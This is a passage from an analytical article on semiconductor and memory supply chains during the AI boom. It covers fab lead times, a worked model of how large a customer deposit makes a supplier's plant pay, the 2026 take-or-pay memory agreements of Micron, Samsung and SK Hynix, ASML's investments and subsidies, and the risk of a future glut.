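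None of these shortens construction, but buying an existing fab can. Micron recently acquired a site in Tongluo, Taiwan, with a fab of about 28,000 square metres, and expected meaningful shipments from it by mid-2027 (*MU Q3 2026 Earnings*, 2026). Micron's second new fab in Idaho was already under construction, but its first wafers were not due until late 2028.

### How large a deposit makes a plant worth building?

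Suppose a parts maker can build a plant for €100 million. If demand lasts, the plant will earn €150 million over its life, after running costs. If demand fades, the plant will stand idle and earn nothing. The parts maker thinks there is a 40% chance of that, so its expected profit in millions of euros is:

0.6 × 150 − 100 = −10

It therefore doesn't build, although the plant would probably make money.

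The customer then offers a deposit, D. The parts maker will return it if the customer buys the parts and keep it if the customer doesn't. The expected profit becomes:

0.6 × 150 + 0.4 × D − 100

This reaches zero when D is 25, so the smallest deposit that makes expansion pay is €25 million. For a plant that costs I, earns V if demand lasts and has a chance q of standing idle, the smallest deposit is:

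D = [I − (1 − q) × V] ÷ q

The next table applies the formula to other cases. If two suppliers have the same doubts, the one with thinner margins needs a much larger deposit.

| Chance that the plant stands idle | Deposit if a busy plant earns €150 million | Deposit if a busy plant earns €130 million |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | None | €30 million |
| 40% | €25 million | €55 million |
| 50% | €50 million | €70 million |
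| 60% | €67 million | €80 million |

A deposit of €25 million makes building now better than never building, but the parts maker might still prefer to wait. Suppose it could find out within a year whether demand will last, but would lose €20 million in profit by waiting. Waiting would then give it a 60% chance of earning €30 million, for an expected profit of €18 million. To make building now equally attractive, the customer would have to put down €70 million, almost three times as much.

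The example ignores interest and assumes that the plant has no other use, that the parts maker cares only about its average profit, and that it can keep the deposit without a dispute. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost €75 million would ask for more than €25 million, while one that could sell its parts elsewhere would accept less.

The customer loses the €25 million deposit 40% of the time, so the deposit costs the customer €10 million on average. A €10 million subsidy would also make the plant break even, but the supplier would keep the subsidy whether or not demand lasted.

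### Nvidia's early orders and Google's late ones

According to Patel, Nvidia ordered from TSMC before Google and Amazon did, agreed not to cancel, and may also have paid deposits. He says TSMC also checked whether makers of circuit boards and memory had enough capacity to match the orders, and found that Nvidia had secured the memory. A check like this makes it expensive to inflate a forecast, because a customer that exaggerated its chip orders would have to exaggerate its orders for the other parts too. In March 2026 Patel put Nvidia's long-term contracts at $90 billion and said it was negotiating three-year deals with memory makers.

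Google's requests came later and more suddenly. Patel says its orders for TPU capacity rose several times within six weeks in the third quarter of 2025, and that Google had to explain the increase to TSMC. Much of the increase was for Anthropic. Google's leaders recognised the company's own need for more chips only after Gemini 3 and a new image generator had attracted many more users, and by then TSMC had little capacity left for 2026. According to Patel, Google has had to fill some of its data centres with Nvidia's chips because it can't get enough TPUs made.

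This account is Patel's reconstruction, and Google and Amazon may have had other reasons to order late. He mentions that one of their chips was delayed by a couple of quarters, which would have left them with less to order. Nvidia's early orders also affected who got TSMC's chips more than how many TSMC made. TSMC had largely settled its 2026 capacity by then, so any fabs it built in response would add capacity later.

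Nvidia takes a risk in exchange for its place in the queue. In 2025 the American government restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for that market. Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge for chips it could not sell and supplies it had already agreed to buy.

### The memory agreements of 2026

Memory makers' "long-term agreements" used to last only 12 months and did not bind customers, Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said in August 2026. By June of that year, Micron had signed 16 take-or-pay contracts, in which the customer pays for an agreed volume whether or not it takes delivery. The contracts have no clause that lets a customer leave, according to Micron (2026).

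In the largest agreements, Micron and the customer negotiate the price every quarter, between a floor and a ceiling. The ceiling is generally the market price in the second quarter of 2026, which protects the customer from further increases. The floor would give Micron a higher gross margin than it earned in the best quarter of any earlier cycle.

Customers also promised $22 billion as security. About $18 billion of this is cash, and the rest is letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay if the customer doesn't. Micron can spend the cash as it likes, according to S&P Global (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Micron plans to return the deposits in the later years of the agreements, but that customers who back out of their agreements will lose theirs.

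Samsung and SK Hynix signed similar agreements. *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법* (Park, 2026) compares their terms with Micron's. *Samsung signs five-year memory deals as chip shortage stretches to 2028* (Wang, 2026) and *SK Hynix's record quarter* (Hsiao, 2026) give the numbers of customers.

| | Micron | Samsung | SK Hynix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements | 16 by June | Five customers by July, five more in final talks | 14 major customers by October |
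| Usual length | Five years, or three for car makers | Five years, extended by a year every year | Five years |
| Protection for the memory maker | Take-or-pay, price floors and deposits | Advance payments and a price floor for standard products | Varies by customer and product |

Samsung plans to put 60% to 70% of its memory capacity under such agreements, according to Park. *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026) gives the same upper figure for the industry. Micron's first 16 agreements covered only about 20% of its DRAM and a third of its flash memory, but it expected contracts to eventually cover at least half of its revenue.

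Micron still bears much of the risk. Fourteen of its agreements guarantee at least $100 billion, or about $22 billion a year until the end of 2030, whereas its revenue was $41.5 billion in a single quarter of 2026. It also planned to spend about $27 billion on plant and equipment that financial year. The guarantees would still matter a great deal in a slump, because Micron's revenue for its whole 2023 financial year was $15.5 billion. By late November Micron had sold at least $150 billion of memory in advance, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *AI Ate the Memory Market* (Faisal, 2026).

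The agreements can also shorten the signal delay further up the chain, because a cloud company's promise to buy memory can help a memory maker commit to machines years before the memory is due. Micron said it learned from the agreements what customers would need in 2028 and beyond, and that they made it more confident about investing. By June it had also signed a multi-year agreement with ASML for EUV machines.

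These agreements came too late to shorten the delay at the start of the AI boom. Customers accepted such strict terms because memory was scarce and prices were rising fast. In early 2023, a five-year commitment would have given memory makers a reason to keep building, but few buyers would have seen a need for one during a glut.

### Paying for a supplier's plant, or owning part of it

In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to buy a combined 23% of ASML for about €3.9 billion and to contribute €1.4 billion to its research over five years. They wanted ASML to speed up its work on EUV machines and on machines for wafers 45 centimetres across.

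ASML passed the money for the shares on to its existing shareholders, so only the €1.4 billion paid for research. The industry later gave up on the larger wafers, and mass production with EUV machines began only around 2019. EUV might have taken even longer without the investment, but nobody can tell how much longer. The money was also meant to speed up development of new machines, which is a different problem from making more of an existing one.

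ASML did something similar with its own supplier. In 2016 it agreed to pay €1 billion for 24.9% of Zeiss SMT, plus about €760 million over six years for research, plant and other investments. The main aim was to develop optics for high-NA machines.

Part-ownership also slightly eases the hold-up problem. If ASML forced Zeiss SMT to accept €100 million less for its optics, ASML's share of the division's profits would fall by about €25 million, but ASML would still gain about €75 million overall, so the stake alone would not protect Zeiss. The later loans and advance payments moved more of the risk to ASML, because Zeiss received the money before it delivered the optics.

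### Subsidies

Governments can also pay part of the cost of a fab. In the nine months to May 2026, Micron received $3.0 billion in government incentives, equal to about 15% of the $19.6 billion it spent on plant and equipment, according to Micron (2026). In the earlier example, 10% was enough for the plant to break even.

However, Micron made a net profit of $47 billion over the same nine months. It could easily have paid for its expansion without public money, so the incentives probably affected where it built more than whether it built.

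Subsidies can shorten or lengthen the delay. Under a 2025 law, the United States offers chip makers a 35% tax credit on plants whose construction begins by the end of 2026, which encourages them to decide quickly. But if a subsidy moves a fab from Taiwan to the United States, construction could take 19 months longer, by Exyte's figures. A company may also delay a project until it has received the money, as Samsung apparently did in Texas.

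### Starting before the orders arrive

ASML is preparing to make 110 low-NA EUV machines in 2028, although in July 2026 it did not yet have orders for all of them. "We're not waiting, we're preempting," Dassen told investors, according to Webull's transcript. If the remaining orders don't come, ASML will bear much of the loss. It is risking less than if it had to build a new factory, because it can make that many machines in its existing cleanrooms. Its suppliers may have more to lose if they add capacity to make the extra parts.

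Building ahead of orders is easier for ASML than for most suppliers, because a customer that needs an EUV machine later will have to buy it from ASML. A company that makes ordinary valves may build early and then lose the order to a rival.

A customer can also build its own fab instead of waiting. Musk has proposed one, called Terafab, and Intel has joined the project, van Gerven reports. The companies that believe in the demand would then decide whether to build, and they would bear the loss if the demand fell short.

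Terafab would shorten the delay in deciding to build a fab, but not the delay in building it. On the earlier schedule for an American fab, a project approved in April 2026 would ship its first chips in August 2030, assuming its manufacturing process already works elsewhere. Terafab would also need machines from the same toolmakers as everyone else. Nearly all of ASML's EUV capacity for 2027 is already booked, so a new customer would have to wait or take machines that another chip maker wanted. Van Gerven suggests that if the fab goes ahead, ASML could become the bottleneck after all.

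### Do customers keep their commitments in a downturn?

During the pandemic shortage, many chip companies signed multi-year agreements with their suppliers. When demand fell in late 2022 and 2023, suppliers renegotiated a number of them:

- GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, revised some agreements and collected payments from customers that bought less than they had promised.
- The wafer makers SUMCO and GlobalWafers let some customers take deliveries later.
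- Himax, a Taiwanese designer of display chips, paid foundries to end some of its agreements early.
- Microchip, an American chip maker, had given priority to customers whose orders could not be cancelled for 12 months. It let customers postpone deliveries in 2023 and ended the programme in early 2024.

The commitments let suppliers collect some compensation or keep the orders for later, but they did not guarantee that a supplier would receive the agreed amount on the agreed date. A supplier may choose not to enforce a contract because it wants the customer's business after the slump. Forcing a customer to take chips it can't yet use also only delays the problem, since the customer will order less until it has used them up.

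Micron's agreements are stricter, and it already holds much of the security in cash. The $22 billion is roughly 22% of the minimum revenue, so it should discourage customers from leaving until prices fall by about that much. Suppose a customer has promised to buy memory for at least $100 and has put down $22. If the market price of that memory falls to $90, breaking the agreement would save the customer $10 but lose it the $22. If the price falls to $60, the customer would save $40, which is more than it would lose. Memory prices have fallen by much more than 22% in past gluts. After such a fall, Micron would have to rely on the courts or on the customer's wish to keep a good relationship.

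The protection grows for a while as the customer makes its purchases. Halfway through the agreement, if Micron hasn't yet returned any of the deposit, the $22 will secure the remaining $50 of purchases, so the customer would gain by leaving only if the price had fallen by more than 44%. No downturn has yet tested these agreements.

### Faster expansion and the next glut

Commitments that persuade suppliers to expand sooner can also persuade them to expand too much. A supplier holding a deposit equal to the full cost of its plant loses nothing if demand fails, so it will build even if that is very likely. This may be reasonable if the customer understands demand better than the supplier does. Cloud companies probably know more about AI demand than a maker of memory or mirrors, but they could all be wrong at the same time.

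Capacity ordered in 2026 will mostly arrive in 2028 or later. A machine ordered at the end of 2026 with a two-year lead time would arrive at the end of 2028. On the earlier schedule for a new fab, its first chips would ship in early 2030. Xinhua reports that some of ASML's customers already want to order for 2029 and 2030. Chips from those machines might not ship until 2031, eight years after the AI boom began.

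Long-term agreements change who suffers in a glut. Suppose memory demand is 100 units in 2026, and memory makers expand capacity to 150 units by 2029 because they expect demand to grow 15% a year. If it grows only 5% a year, it reaches 116 units, and 34 units of capacity stand idle. Without agreements, the memory makers share the surplus, and on average 23% of their capacity stands idle. If agreements cover 90 units, only 26 units of demand remain for the other 60 units of capacity, so more than half of that capacity stands idle. Prices outside the agreements could then collapse even while contract prices hold. If customers with agreements can resell memory they don't need, they will push those prices down further.

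The agreements also end long before the new fabs wear out. Micron's second Idaho fab is due to make its first wafers in late 2028, and most of Micron's current agreements end in 2030, so they will cover only about the fab's first two years. Samsung adds a year to its agreements every year, which would reduce this problem if customers keep agreeing to the extensions once memory is plentiful.

The risk remains even if it moves to cloud companies. According to Patel, OpenAI and Anthropic are the cloud companies' biggest customers, and OpenAI rents most of its computing under five-year contracts. If AI revenue disappointed, the developers might be unable to pay the cloud companies, which would still owe memory makers for chips they no longer needed. Patel says shares in Oracle and CoreWeave fell in the second half of 2025 because investors doubted that OpenAI could pay for everything it had ordered.

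Any glut may be milder than past ones. Micron says its agreements cover less memory than customers wanted, so demand could probably fall somewhat before customers needed less than they had agreed to buy. More than half of the planned increase in Micron's capital spending in the 2027 financial year will go on construction, so if demand weakened it could still buy fewer machines, apart from those already under contract.
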